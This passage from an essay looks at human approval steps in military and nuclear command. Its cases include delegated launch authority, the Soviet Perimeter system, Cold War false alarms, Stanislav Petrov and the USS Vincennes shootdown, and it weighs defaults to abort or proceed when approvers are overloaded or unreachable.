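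A commander with delegated authority to use nuclear weapons could misjudge a local fight. In January 1961, John F. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy kept the instructions that delegated this authority, but later governments narrowed them. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal delegation, for the defence of North America, ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

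Better radios, satellites and command posts made this withdrawal of delegated authority possible. The history suggests that a military that wants to delegate fewer decisions should invest in communications with its approvers, because a rule against delegation won't last if nobody can reach them. Where delegation is still necessary, the authorization should specify the act and the conditions, and expire when contact returns. A submarine captain authorized to sink a vessel that has fired on the submarine has much less room for error than one authorized to respond to "hostile activity".

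### When the approver is out of contact

An approver may be asleep, travelling, dead, or cut off by jamming. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card that identified him to the nuclear command centre. The FBI recovered the card from the trash. The vice president could have acted in his place, but the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult if an attack killed the president first.

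From 1957 to 1968, the United States met this danger with a default to proceed. Standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the country. The response would target both the Soviet Union and China, apparently regardless of which had attacked. In October 1968, every adviser present at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he did.

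The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same purpose, and it entered service in the mid-1980s. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it. In Hoffman's account, the leadership first had to switch the system on during a crisis. If contact with the military leadership then failed and sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

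Accounts conflict on how much freedom the crew had. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, while some former officials have described a system that could launch without people. Even if there was a crew, outsiders don't know whether it could refuse or was only expected to carry out a checklist. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but its current design is secret.

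Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. This is a serious argument because a default to proceed can give the human more time. But the approach only works if the sensors and crew don't mistake something else for an attack, and no peacetime test can fully check that.

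For conventional forces, a simple calculation favours aborting. Let *p* be the probability that the blocked action is justified when contact fails, *M* the harm from missing a justified action, and *W* the harm from carrying out an unjustified one. Proceeding is better only if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

If a wrongful first strike on another country would do 50 times as much harm as failing to launch a justified one, the probability that the strike is justified has to exceed 50/51, or about 98 percent, before a system launches it without approval. A lost communications link can't provide that confidence, because storms, broken antennas and routine jamming can also cut the link. The threshold is lower for an interceptor, because firing at a false track usually wastes only a munition, though Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

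A military can also pass the request down a list of successors, so that losing one person doesn't trigger the default. Each successor needs the same evidence and the same authority to refuse, or else staff can keep passing the request down the list until someone approves it.

### Deliberate overload

An enemy can overload the approval step. One approver would need ten hours to review the 200 decoys in the earlier example at three minutes each. Hackers could do the same without decoys. Chambers and colleagues mention the risk that a third party could inject false data into US warning systems to trigger an alarm.

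If the system aborts a strike when no one answers the request in time, overloading the approvers can prevent an attack but can't cause one. That is a real military weakness, and an enemy would try to exploit it at the start of an invasion. Proceeding by default is worse, because an enemy or a third party could flood the approvers with false requests so that real strikes go ahead without review.

The best protection is a separate queue, with its own approvers, for the few most serious actions. A flood of requests to move drones then wouldn't delay a request to strike a command post. Approvers could also refuse similar requests in bulk, as long as they had to approve each one individually.

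### Three false alarms and an airliner

People often cite Cold War false alarms as proof that a human will catch a machine's mistake. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US missile warning centre showed a full-scale Soviet attack because the warning computers were displaying a test scenario. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the alarm didn't look like a local glitch. Bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the president's airborne command post took off (Kimball 2019). Officers resolved the alarm within minutes because they could check the satellites and radars directly, and neither showed any missiles.

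On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip caused another warning. According to The Black Vault, a site that publishes declassified documents, the screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200. A real attack wouldn't disappear and return, so operators had reason to doubt the warning, but bomber crews had already begun manning their aircraft.

One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned that it was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980.

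In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, treated the alert as false because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles and he knew the system was unproven. Arab News credits him with preventing a retaliatory strike. That may overstate his role, since his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. Petrov told the BBC, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." If he was right, the rule that a human had to report the alarm would not have been enough without that officer's temperament.

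In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) points out that Petrov had a single alarm and asks what he would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. He might have had less time for each alert, and a display of several hundred missiles might have removed his main reason for doubt.

Chambers and colleagues are more reassured by this record. They note that people correctly identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use, and that the United States has added safeguards since. This is good evidence that the checks can work, but there have been few severe tests. If people caught five serious false alarms out of five, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent (at that rate, the chance of catching all five is 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent). Crews also dismissed many smaller alarms, so the real rate is probably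 far lower, but nobody can show that it is low enough.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

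The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack led the crew to distort what their instruments showed. They expected an attack because an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark the year before, and intelligence had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas. A stray military identification signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground there, seemed to confirm their expectation.

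The crew of the Vincennes had a kind of remote approval. According to Fogarty's report, they told the regional task force commander that they intended to fire on a closing F-14 and asked him to concur. He agreed, on condition that they warn the aircraft first. But he was relying on the crew's own description of the aircraft, which was wrong. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, looked at the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat.

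The American officers in 1979 could consult sensors that the faulty computer didn't control, they weren't in a battle, and they could wait briefly without losing the ability to respond. These advantages, rather than a couple of extra minutes, explain why they did better. The captain of the Vincennes, by contrast, believed that waiting might get his crew killed. A remote approver with an independent radar picture, or a call to the Sides, might have prevented the shootdown.

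### Which designs still work under strain

An approval step degrades safely if haste, overload and lost contact cause it to allow fewer dangerous actions, but it becomes a formality if they cause it to allow more. The table applies this test to four designs.

| Design | If requests rise fivefold | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of grave acts, abort on silence | Approvers can probably still review each one | Listed acts stop |
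| Broad detector, abort on silence | More than half of flagged actions lapse unread | All flagged actions stop |
| Broad detector, proceed on silence | More than half of flagged actions go ahead unread | All flagged actions go ahead |
| Interceptors that fire unless a supervisor stops them | The supervisor can only stop the whole system | They keep firing within preset limits |

The short list works best under time pressure. It requires little of the approver, and when it fails, the result is a blocked strike that commanders can usually order later. The broad detector with an abort default also prevents unreviewed escalation, but it would stop so many harmless actions in a crisis that commanders would soon want a waiver. If the same detector defaults to proceeding, approval becomes a formality in any serious crisis.

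For interceptors, the meaningful approval happens when officials set the limits on firing. A narrow limit, such as firing only at objects too small to carry people, would do more to prevent another shootdown like that of Iran Air Flight 655 than giving someone four seconds to approve a shot.

Even with a short list, a default to abort doesn't protect against an approver who says yes too quickly. Militaries can test for this in exercises. They could send five times as many requests, cut the link to the approver and insert a few false reports, then count how many actions went ahead without proper review.
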